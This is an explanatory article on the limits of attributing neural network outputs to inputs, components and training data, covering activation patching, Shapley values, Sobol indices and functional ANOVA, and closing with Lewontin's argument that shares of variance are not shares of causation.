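# Limits of attributing a neural network's output to its parts

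## What it means to divide an output among parts

Attribution means dividing a neural network's output, or the variation in that output, among parts of the system that produced it. The parts may be words in a prompt, units inside the network or examples in the training data, and each part gets a score. Researchers use these scores to explain single decisions, find the units behind a behaviour and trace errors to bad data. The scores are often simple to calculate but harder to interpret, because a division can be correct without showing how the network computes its answer.

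An analyst can know every number in a trained network and still understand very little of what those numbers do. Training has fixed the network's parameters, the numbers that multiply and shift its inputs, so anyone with a copy can write out the full function and read or overwrite every intermediate value. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that biological systems allow far less access. It adds that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand what the network learns from it.

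Attribution also needs a single number to divide. A language model takes in tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a score that is then converted to a probability. After the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an analyst might divide the logit of "Rome". In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) mostly divide a margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the incorrect ones. A part that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probability, yet it gets a high score when the analyst divides the "Rome" logit and zero when the analyst divides the margin.

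### The running sum inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates that vector. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block made up of units known as neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector running through the stack as a "residual stream": the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If $x^l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$, then

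$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \sum_h a^{l,h} + m^l,$$

where $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m^l$ the output of the feed-forward block. The heads of one layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add.

After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ converts the stream into logits. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so researchers at Bau Lab move $W_U$ inside it and obtain the logits as a total of separate terms:

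$$\text{logits} = W_U x^0 + \sum_{l,h} W_U a^{l,h} + \sum_l W_U m^l.$$

In a made-up example, a logit of 9 for "Rome" might be the sum of 1 from the embedding, 5 from one attention head and 3 from a feed-forward block in a later layer.

Real transformers rescale the stream before using it, by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the sum is exact only if that factor is held at its value for the current input. The terms also depend on one another. Deleting the head changes the later block's input, so the block might add 4 instead of 3. The logit would then fall by 4, although the head had added 5. The literature therefore separates a component's direct contribution from its total effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) extends the additive account further into the network by also freezing the routing weights, which in an attention head set how much each position draws on the others.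 Every score then splits exactly over the components that wrote to the stream, but the split describes a network whose routing cannot respond to a change.

### Inputs, components and training examples

An analyst can divide the same output among different sets of parts, including input features and internal components. Input features are the pixels of an image, the tokens of a prompt or the entries of a record. If a model gives a medical diagnosis, for example, feature attribution scores the symptoms. Internal components are layers, heads, neurons or learned feature directions, which are patterns across many neurons extracted by a separately trained model. Analysts use these directions because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Nothing in the network determines how fine the division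 should be. Shah and colleagues split one image-classifying transformer of 12 blocks into 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix.

Training examples are a different sort of part because they are absent when the network runs. They influenced the parameters during training, and the direct way to measure that influence is to retrain the network without them. This takes more computation and also makes the question harder to specify. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems whose later training data depend on what they have already learned. If one experience is removed, the analyst must decide whether the later data stay the same or the altered learner collects new data. According to the paper, disagreements in that literature are usually about which of these hypothetical histories is meant, and seldom about the quality of the estimate.

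### Reference values, ablation and patching

An attribution is a set of scores that divides an output, or variation in it, among parts, as in the split of 9 into 1, 5 and 3. Most attributions divide a difference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive method needs a point of comparison, or reference value, whether or not the user states it. If the "Rome" logit is 9 on the actual prompt and 2 on a blank one, the scores divide the difference of 7 among the parts. Common references for an input are zero, the population average, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image.

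The same need arises inside the network. Write $F$ for the output and $o$ for the activation of some component, meaning the value it takes on the current input. Force $o$ to take another value $\tilde{o}$, let the rest of the network run, and record

$$\Delta F = F(o \leftarrow \tilde{o}) - F(o).$$

In ablation, $\tilde{o}$ is a reference value such as zero or the component's mean. For example, one can replace a head's output with its average over a thousand prompts and measure how far the "Rome" logit falls. Shah and colleagues warn that zeroing a component does not remove it. Later components still receive an input, often one unlike any they received in training, and the measured change includes their response to it.

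Activation patching takes $\tilde{o}$ from a run on another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. The experimenter checks whether the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats the procedure for the other activations. The source prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Activations from the Louvre prompt pick out components that handle the landmark, while activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" pick out those that handle the language of the prompt. The experiment misses components that the change of prompt does not affect. Usage varies, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching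 as a type of ablation. The separate names are still useful because replacing an activation with an average tests something different from replacing it with an activation from another prompt.

### One output, or variation across many

A purely additive model shows what all these procedures have in common. Let

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 2 + 3x_1 + 4x_2,$$

and take the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ with zero as the reference for both. The output is 12, the reference output is 2, and there are 10 units to divide. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, whatever the value of $x_2$; setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 4. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over all orders of adding the parts, must therefore give 6 and 4. Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes on the way from the reference to the input, finds a constant slope of 3 over a distance of 2 and also arrives at 6. A regression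 fitted to random deletions returns the same numbers. So does component attribution, if each product $3x_1$ and $4x_2$ counts as a component.

Even here, the agreement depends on the methods sharing an output and a reference and all dividing a difference. The slopes alone are 3 and 4, which puts $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both the coefficient $w_j$ and the product $w_j x_j$ as natural attributions for a linear model, the first global and the second local. The coefficient is the effect of increasing the feature by one unit, and the product is what the feature's present value adds to the output.

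Now suppose that across a whole dataset $x_2$ always equals 1, while $x_1$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The variance of the output is $3^2 \times 1 = 9$, all of it from $x_1$. The feature $x_2$ adds 4 to every output but accounts for none of the variation. Conversely, $x_1$ is the only source of variation, but on an input where it equals its mean, its score relative to the mean is zero. A part's contribution to one output is therefore different from its share of the variation across outputs, and a method that measures one correctly can be useless for measuring the other. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) classifies existing methods partly by this distinction. It separates methods that explain single predictions from those that measure sensitivity across a distribution, such as Sobol indices, which are shares of variance,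 and those that measure effects on the model's average loss.

### When parts interact

Real networks are not additive, and the agreement breaks down where parts interact, meaning that no sum of their separate effects reproduces the output. In "not bad," for example, neither word alone carries the mild approval. Logic gates show the problem with scoring each part by how much the output drops when that part is removed. If an output of 1 requires both A and B, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two scores add up to twice the output. If either A or B is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they produce the whole output.

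In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) altered the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma, so that one answer was clearly right. GPT-4o mini gave that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP, a method that scores features one at a time, attributed the failures to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. Their own method, SPEX, which searches for interactions, identified a joint effect of four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". When all four were replaced with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to near zero. Replacing four words disturbs a prompt more than replacing one, and the post gives no result for replacing four other words, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the single-word scores than for this particular group.

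The number of possible groups doubles with every added part, and SPEX is feasible only because it assumes that few interactions matter and that those involve few parts. Interactions may also be spread unevenly across layers. On a set of American history exam questions, Butler and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers contributed largely independently, while interactions, mostly between heads in the same layer, grew in later layers. If that holds more widely, additive scores should work better for early layers than for later ones.

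### A shared set of techniques

Research on attributing outputs to inputs, components and training data developed in separate communities with separate vocabularies. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) propose treating all three as the problem of finding a function that assigns scores to chosen parts for a given output. They argue that most methods rely on one of three techniques, whether they score inputs, components or training data. The table gives an example of each technique from their classification.

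| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a part and record the effect | Occlusion: cover pixels with a grey square | Leave-one-out: retrain without one example | Causal tracing: restore one activation in a corrupted run |
| Use gradients (slopes) to estimate the effect | Slope of the output with respect to each pixel | Influence functions: approximate retraining | Attribution patching: approximate activation patching |
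| Fit a linear model to many changes | LIME: mask random sets of features | Datamodels: retrain on random subsets | COAR: ablate random sets of components |

Attribution methods for inputs, training data and components do resemble one another closely. LIME, Datamodels and COAR all switch off random subsets of parts, record the outputs, and fit a regression whose coefficients are the scores. Gaps in the proposed classification also suggest methods to try. For example, second derivatives are common in work on inputs and training data, but the classification lists no use of them for components. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX, which needs less computation, lend the proposal some support. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies a single procedure for finding interactions to prompts, a classifier's training images and attention heads.

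Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge objections to their proposal. The three areas have distinct aims and may do better if kept separate, and some methods, such as those that learn new feature directions, fit none of the three techniques. They also concede that gradient-based methods compute gradients for different purposes, which limits the proposal more than they acknowledge. Efficiency gains and known failures may carry over between targets that share a technique, but the scores still differ in meaning. A coefficient from Datamodels concerns networks that someone would have to train, while one from COAR concerns a damaged copy of the network being studied.

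### Three uses of a score

People use attribution scores to predict the effect of a change, choose where to intervene, and infer the mechanism. Scores that work for one of these uses may not work for another, so the following sections test each use separately.

Prediction is the easiest to check. Shah and colleagues build it into their definition of component attribution, under which the scores of the components left intact, plus a constant, should add up to approximately the network's output after any set of ablations. For the transformer with 82,944 components, they fitted scores to 200,000 random ablations per image, each zeroing 5% of the components, and then compared the predicted outputs with the actual ones for ablations not used in the fitting. COAR's predictions correlated better with the actual outputs than those of four rival methods, on this network and on two others. This is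 a good result for a linear formula applied to a highly non-linear system, but correlation does not measure errors of scale, and accuracy on random sets of components is weak evidence of accuracy on sets chosen deliberately.

Scores that rank the parts only roughly may be enough for choosing where to intervene. Shah and colleagues used theirs to correct individual errors and to make a classifier "forget" a class. Butler and colleagues used theirs to decide which heads to prune, and in some cases task performance improved. A poor ranking can still waste effort on the wrong parts. The *Locate, Steer, and Improve* survey cautions that a strongly active component may be irrelevant to the output, for instance because a later layer cancels it, and recommends using activation size only as a first screen.

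The mechanism is the organised series of steps by which parts of a network turn an input into an output. Heimersheim and Nanda give an imaginary example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". Many researchers hope to find such mechanisms through attribution. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how language models keep track of single and multiple entities, describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering that attributes a prediction to a sparse set of components.

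Shah and colleagues remark that, trivially, a network's components combine through the computation graph, the full list of operations that defines the network. People want a shorter account that still holds on new inputs, and attribution scores may not contain one. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A ranking of its neurons could have identified the ones that mattered without showing that the network used trigonometry. Reverse engineering, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, involves breaking the system into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. Attribution starts from parts that someone has already chosen and helps narrow down which of them need explaining.

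## Shares of variance and interactions

Suppose someone has to guess a network's output $Y$ and pays the square of the error. With no information, the best guess is the mean of $Y$, and the expected cost is the variance of $Y$. If the guesser first learns the value of a variable $X$, the best guess becomes $E[Y \mid X]$, the mean of $Y$ among cases with that value. The expected cost falls to the average variance that remains within such cases. The variance that $X$ explains is the size of this fall:

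$$\text{Var}(Y) - E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)] = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid X]).$$

In a made-up example, a classifier's margin has a variance of 10 over a collection of photographs, and an average variance of 6 among photographs taken in the same light. Lighting then explains the remaining 4, or 40% of the variance.

The definition refers to the best possible prediction from $X$, whereas $R^2$ (usually one minus the ratio of a model's squared error to the variance) measures how well one fitted model predicts. If $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and $Y = X^2$, the best straight line is flat and has an $R^2$ of zero, although $X$ determines $Y$ and so explains all of its variance. $R^2$ can also be too high, because a flexible model that memorises its data reaches an $R^2$ of 1 on those data even when $X$ is useless. On fresh data, apart from sampling error, $R^2$ cannot exceed the share of variance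 that $X$ explains.

The word "explained" promises more than the calculation delivers. The blog post *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012) fits a smooth curve to the number of deaths in Chicago on each day from 1987 to 2000, using nothing but the date, and obtains an $R^2$ of about a third. Nobody would say that the date caused a third of the variation. The same post shows that even a true linear relationship has no $R^2$ of its own. If $Y = a + bX + \text{noise}$, with variance $v$ for $X$ and $s$ for the noise, then

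$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 v}{b^2 v + s},$$

which runs from 0 towards 1 as $X$ becomes more spread out, while $a$, $b$ and the noise stay the same. A share of variance therefore describes a function together with a distribution over its inputs.

### Main effects and interactions

If a network computes its output without randomness, its inputs together explain all the variance in that output. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) divides this variance among the inputs by first splitting the function itself into parts. It credits a group of variables only with what no smaller group within it can explain. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) traces the technique to Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 work on designed experiments.

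For a function $F(x_1, x_2)$ the rule produces four terms:

$$f_0 = E[F], \qquad f_1(x_1) = E[F \mid x_1] - f_0, \qquad f_2(x_2) = E[F \mid x_2] - f_0,$$

$$f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = F - f_0 - f_1 - f_2.$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean output. The main effect $f_1$ is the average output at a given value of $x_1$ minus that mean, and $f_2$ is defined the same way for $x_2$. The interaction $f_{12}$ is what remains of $F$ after subtracting the other three terms, so the four terms add up to $F$.

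Their variances add up too, provided $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances, so the covariances have to vanish. The two main effects depend on separate, independent variables and each averages to zero, which makes $E[f_1 f_2] = E[f_1]\,E[f_2] = 0$. For the interaction, hold $x_1$ at some value and average over $x_2$:

$$E[f_{12} \mid x_1] = E[F \mid x_1] - f_0 - f_1(x_1) - E[f_2 \mid x_1] = -E[f_2 \mid x_1].$$

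Under independence, knowing $x_1$ reveals nothing about $x_2$, so the last term is just the overall mean of $f_2$, which is zero. The interaction averages to zero at every value of $x_1$, and multiplying it by $f_1(x_1)$, a constant at that value, cannot change this. The same argument works for $x_2$. The terms are then orthogonal, meaning that the average product of any two is zero, and

$$\text{Var}(F) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_{12}^2,$$

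where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one term. The argument breaks down for correlated variables, whose shares need separate treatment. With $d$ independent variables the recipe is the same, but there are $2^d$ terms, one for every possible group.

A product in a formula need not be an interaction in this sense. According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), $x_1 x_2$ is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. Take two independent variables with mean 10 and variance 1. Then

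$$x_1 x_2 = 100 + 10(x_1 - 10) + 10(x_2 - 10) + (x_1 - 10)(x_2 - 10),$$

and the last three terms have variances of 100, 100 and 1. The interaction takes less than 0.5% of the total. Shift both means to zero and it takes everything.

The way a function is written doesn't reveal its main effects and interactions either. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that an additive model with interaction terms can often be rewritten so that its effects appear to change while its predictions do not. For instance, $x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$ equals $(x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1$, but the second version seems to have no main effects. Functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity once the input distribution is fixed. If the two variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the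 variance in either version.

### AND, OR and XOR

Suppose two components, A and B, are each on half the time, independently of each other. The output could be AND (1 when both are on), OR (1 when at least one is on), or XOR (1 when exactly one is on).

For AND, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$. The average output is 1/2 when A is on and 0 when A is off, so the main effect of A is plus or minus 1/4 around the overall average of 1/4, with a variance of 1/16. B's main effect has the same variance, and the remaining 1/16 is due to the interaction.

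| Function | Mean output | Total variance | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| OR | 3/4 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

AND and OR get identical shares, and the reason lies in a pair of formulas from Lengerich and colleagues. Let $z$ be 1 when exactly one component is on and −1 otherwise. With A and B taking the values 0 and 1,

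$$\text{AND} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(A - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(B - \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac14 z,$$

$$\text{OR} = \tfrac34 + \tfrac12\left(A - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(B - \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac14 z.$$

The main effects are the same functions in both cases, AND and OR. Only the constant and the sign of the interaction differ, and neither affects the variance. An analyst can therefore tell AND from OR using the interaction function, but not using only its share of the variance. The difference matters to anyone who wants to switch the behaviour off, because disabling either component is enough under AND, while both must be disabled under OR.

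A component can have no main effect and still affect the output, as XOR shows. Learning that A is on leaves the best guess for the output at 1/2, so A explains none of the variance by itself. Yet switching A always changes the output. The direction of the change depends on B, and the two directions cancel in the average. The same is true of B, so a researcher who discarded every component without a main effect would discard both.

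All these figures assume that A and B are each on half the time. At other frequencies the shares change, even though the gates stay the same. Lewontin starts from this fact when he argues that shares of variance are not shares of causation.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices express the terms of functional ANOVA as fractions of the total variance. The first-order index of a variable contains its main effect only. The total index adds every interaction in which the variable takes part. For two variables,

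$$S_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\text{Var}(F)}, \qquad S_{T_1} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_{12}^2}{\text{Var}(F)}.$$

*On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) credits the first-order index to Sobol in 1993 and the total index to Homma and Saltelli in 1996. For AND and OR, each component has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. For XOR, each has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because the full share of variance from an interaction is counted in the total index of every component involved.

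The total index of a variable can be found by drawing an input at random, recording the output, redrawing that variable while holding the others fixed, and recording the output again. Half the average squared change is the numerator of the total index, a result Mase and colleagues attribute to Jansen. Under AND, redrawing A changes the output only if B is on and A's new value differs from the old, which happens a quarter of the time. Half of that is 1/8, which is two thirds of the output's variance of 3/16, so A's total index is 2/3. The total index therefore measures the average squared effect of a kind of ablation in which the replacement value is drawn at random.

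*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) gives the usual reading of the pair. A variable with a low total index is unimportant, and one can freeze it at a default value. A large gap between the two indices indicates strong interactions. A low first-order index alone does not justify freezing anything, as a standard test function shows:

$$F = \sin x_1 + 7 \sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\, x_3^4 \sin x_1.$$

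The variable $x_3$ appears only as a multiplier of $\sin x_1$, which averages to zero over the test's range of inputs, so $x_3$ has no main effect. But its interaction with $x_1$ accounts for 24.4% of the variance, compared with 31.4% for the main effect of $x_1$ and 44.2% for that of $x_2$.

Limmer, Udluft and Otte (2024), in *Neural-ANOVA*, came close to these shares with a neural network, estimating 25.6%, 30.5% and 43.9%. They trained the network in a form that turns an average over all its inputs into a sum over the corners of the input range. The number of corners doubles with each added input, and they report satisfactory speed and stability only up to about ten inputs. This form can also make the network less accurate. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, with eight inputs, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for an ordinary network.

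Neither Sobol index gives scores that both include interactions and add up to the total. The Shapley value does. Treat the variables as a team, and let the value of any group be the variance that its members explain together. With two variables, $x_1$ explains $\sigma_1^2$ if it joins first and adds $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_{12}^2$ if it joins second, so its average contribution is $\sigma_1^2 + \tfrac12 \sigma_{12}^2$. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, restate the general result, which Owen had proved in 2014. For independent variables,

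$$\phi_j = \sum_{u \ni j} \frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|},$$

where the sum covers every group $u$ that contains $j$, and $|u|$ is the size of the group. Each interaction is split equally among its members. The result lies between the first-order and total indices (before division by the total variance), and never above their midpoint, since an interaction has at least two members and no member gets more than half.

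Scores that add up lose detail. Each component's Shapley share is exactly one half in AND, OR, XOR and the plain sum A + B. The two Sobol indices do distinguish the sum (1/2 and 1/2), AND (1/3 and 2/3) and XOR (0 and 1). The equal Shapley split in XOR comes from the requirement that interchangeable components receive equal scores, not from anything in XOR that makes half of the output's variation belong to A.

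### Sobol indices for image classifiers

The function $F$ can be any number that a network computes. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) uses a single neuron's activation as $F$ and studies how it varies when several image augmentations (artificial changes to the picture) are applied at once. Functional ANOVA can also use a language model's internal activations as its variables, though these may not be independent.

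*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applies Sobol indices to a single prediction by generating a distribution of inputs from one image. The method lays an 11 × 11 grid over the image and gives each of the 121 regions a mask value between 0 and 1, which fades the region towards black. The mask values are sampled independently, so the variances of the individual and interaction terms add up to the total variance of the output. The resulting scores describe how the classifier responds to fading parts of one picture, not how its output varies across natural photographs.

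A full decomposition would have $2^{121}$ terms. Fel and colleagues estimated only a first-order and a total index for each region, and used the total index for their main explanations. They drew two sets of 32 masks. For each region, they copied the first set, swapped in that region's values from the second, and ran the classifier again. The region's total index was half the mean squared change in the class score, divided by the variance of the score. Including the runs on the two original sets, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per image.

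Comparing the first-order and total indices was meant to reveal interactions between regions. In one illustration, the tufts on a cat's ears scored higher on the total index than on the first-order index, and Fel and colleagues concluded that the tufts mattered only when an eye was present. A gap between the indices cannot establish this, because it would also appear if the tufts mattered only when the eye was hidden, just as OR has the same gap as AND.

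The main competitor was RISE, which covers random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image. The first comparison used the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn by people around the object. The Sobol method beat RISE on all four combinations of network and dataset, by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, and took about half the time (6.4 seconds against 13.2). GradCAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, did about as well in 0.015 seconds. The Sobol method's advantage was therefore limited to cases where the analyst can see only the network's outputs.

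The Pointing Game rewards agreement with people, but a classifier may rely on something other than the object. Fel and colleagues therefore also used Deletion, which turns pixels grey in order of importance and measures how fast the class score falls. The reverse test, Insertion, starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first. They put their Insertion results in a supplement, arguing that the first few pixels influence the score too much. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced a rival method, HSIC attribution, reported results for both tests. The table combines its Insertion scores with the Deletion scores from 2021.

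| Test | Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Sobol total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| | RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| | Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | Sobol total index | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.309 | 0.331 |
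| | RISE | 0.554 | 0.485 | 0.439 | 0.443 |

The Sobol method scores slightly better than RISE on Deletion and better than Integrated Gradients on one of the four networks, but it scores much worse than RISE on Insertion on every network. The 2022 paper adds little independent support for the Deletion result because its Sobol scores were probably copied from the 2021 paper. They match to the third decimal on all four networks, although the 2022 paper reports using 1,000 images and the original used 2,000.

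Results on text showed how much the method depends on the choice of masks. Fel and colleagues applied it to film reviews, using masks that removed half the words on average. Deleting one word at a time identified the important words better. On BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the reviews, it scored 0.531, against 0.662 for the Sobol total index (lower is better). When they kept the same classifier and reviews but used masks that removed far fewer words, the Sobol index's score improved to 0.527.

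Later work uses other methods. *Less is More* (2025) treats HSIC attribution as the state of the art among perturbation methods and reports beating it by 34.5% on Deletion and 47.0% on Insertion for a ResNet-101 network. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) observes that perturbation scores of this kind were not necessarily optimised for the order in which Insertion restores the regions. Interactions make this a problem for total indices. If either of two regions is enough for the classifier to recognise the object, both can have high total indices, but restoring the second adds little once the first has been restored.

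## Lewontin's argument that shares of variance are not shares of causation

Geneticists divided variance into shares long before neural network researchers did. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance in a population that is associated with genetic differences. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80%, and some people concluded that spending more on schools would do little for children with low scores. The population geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) attacked this kind of inference in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. He pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely when the environment changes. For example, an inborn error of metabolism comes from a single faulty gene, yet some of these disorders can be treated. Lewontin blamed the statistical method as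 well as the people who misread it, and his argument applies to any division of variance among interacting causes.

### Interacting causes of one event

Lewontin argues that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of the result each one produced. If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Splitting a person's height into a genetic part and an environmental part makes no more sense. The same problem arises for an AND gate with both components on, because its output of 1 needs both and no part of it belongs to either.

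Scientists get around the difficulty, on his account, by dividing differences between individuals instead. If $Y$ is one individual's score on a trait and $\mu$ the population mean, then

$$Y - \mu = (G - \mu) + (E - \mu) + GE + e,$$

where $G$ is the average score of everyone with the same genotype and $E$ the average score of everyone in the same environment. $GE$ is the interaction, and $e$ covers measurement error and other random deviations. Apart from $e$, this is functional ANOVA with two variables.

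The equation is true by definition, since $GE$ and $e$ include whatever the first two terms miss. It also expresses every term in units of the trait. If $E - \mu$ is close to zero for everybody, they may all live in much the same environment, or their environments may differ greatly without affecting the trait. Anyone who plans to change the environment has to know which is true, and the equation doesn't show which. Lewontin objects that the deviation from the mean has replaced the trait as the object of study.

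### The norm of reaction

The planner needs what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. A graph of it against temperature, for example, has one line for each genotype. Lewontin plotted Dobzhansky and Spassky's 1944 data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most did well at some and poorly at others. Their lines crossed, so no single ranking of the genotypes held at every temperature.

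Such tables are hard to obtain. Experimenters can breed many flies with the same genes, but they cannot raise the same person in a range of environments, and Lewontin accepts that norms of reaction for complex human traits cannot be obtained. A table also leaves out every condition the experimenter held constant. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, notes that a norm of reaction may stop being a reliable guide if, say, the acidity changes. A logic gate's norm of reaction is its truth table, so gates are convenient for checking the rest of the argument.

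### The same function in a different population

Let A be on with frequency $p$ and B with frequency $q$, independently of each other. For an AND gate, the variance of the output divides into

$$\sigma_A^2 = q^2\,p(1-p), \qquad \sigma_B^2 = p^2\,q(1-q), \qquad \sigma_{AB}^2 = p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

A's main effect includes $q^2$, so the variance attributed to A depends on how often B is on. Lewontin argues that genetic variance likewise depends on which environments are common, and environmental variance on which genotypes are common. He calls the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion".

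When both components are on half the time, A, B and their interaction each account for a third of the variance. If A is instead on 90% of the time and B stays at 50%, the three variances become 0.0225, 0.2025 and 0.0225, out of a total of 0.2475. B then accounts for 82%, and A and the interaction for 9% each. The truth table has not changed, and the output is still 1 only when both are on. B's share is larger because A is nearly always on, so B usually determines whether the output is 1.

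The shares shift even more for XOR. When A and B are each on half the time, neither has a main effect, and the interaction accounts for all the variance. If A is on 90% of the time and B is still on half the time, the output is 1 in 10% of the cases where B is on and in 90% of those where B is off. B's main effect is therefore plus or minus 0.4, with a variance of 0.16, which is 64% of the total of 0.25. The interaction accounts for the other 36%. A's share is still zero, because the output averages 1/2 whether A is on or off.

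Lewontin describes the same thing with two genotypes whose lines both rise with temperature and cross in the middle. Over the full temperature range, the genotypes have equal averages and genotype interacts strongly with temperature. In a population that lives mostly at the cold end, one genotype does better at almost every temperature the population experiences, so the analysis of variance finds a large genetic effect and very little interaction.

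Lewontin argues that a larger sample would not solve the problem. The 82% is the correct figure for that population, and a million more observations at the same frequencies would only make it more precise. But the population is not a random draw from the norm of reaction, because selection, migration and social history have determined which combinations occur in it and how often.

### Removing a source of variance

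Jensen had described genetic variance as the variation that would be left if everyone had the same environment. Lewontin answered that equalising the environment might increase the total variation, because two genotypes that differ little in the environments common now may differ a great deal in the one a government chooses for everybody.

The AND gate with equal frequencies has an output variance of 3/16. If A is fixed at on, the output copies B, and its variance rises by a third to 1/4 even though A no longer varies. If A is fixed at off, the output is always 0 and has no variance. The average of these two variances is 1/8, which is below 3/16. The definition of explained variance guarantees a fall only in this average, which weights each value of A by how common it is. Someone who intervenes has to fix A at one value, and the effect depends on which value they choose, the truth table and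 how often B is on.

### Additive causes

Lewontin allows one exception, when the difference between any two genotypes is the same in every environment. The lines on the graph are then parallel and the causes are additive. In that case, an analysis of variance can recover the functional relationship, and he says the distribution of genotypes and environments no longer matters.

In an additive model, the effect of each cause does not depend on how much the causes vary, but its share of the variance does. In $F = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, with independent variables that each have a variance of 1, $x_1$ accounts for 36% of the variance and $x_2$ for 64%. If the variance of $x_1$ rises to 4, its share rises to 69%, although the slopes are still 3 and 4.

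Lewontin examines why many researchers assume additivity without having established it. Some appeal to simplicity. He calls this a prejudice and notes that in dynamic systems, main effects can fade near equilibrium until interactions dominate. Others say that an additive model is a good first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. But mathematicians keep only those terms when they want to know how a function behaves near one point, which here corresponds to the population mean. Researchers who defend additivity this way therefore accept Lewontin's criticism that the analysis is local.

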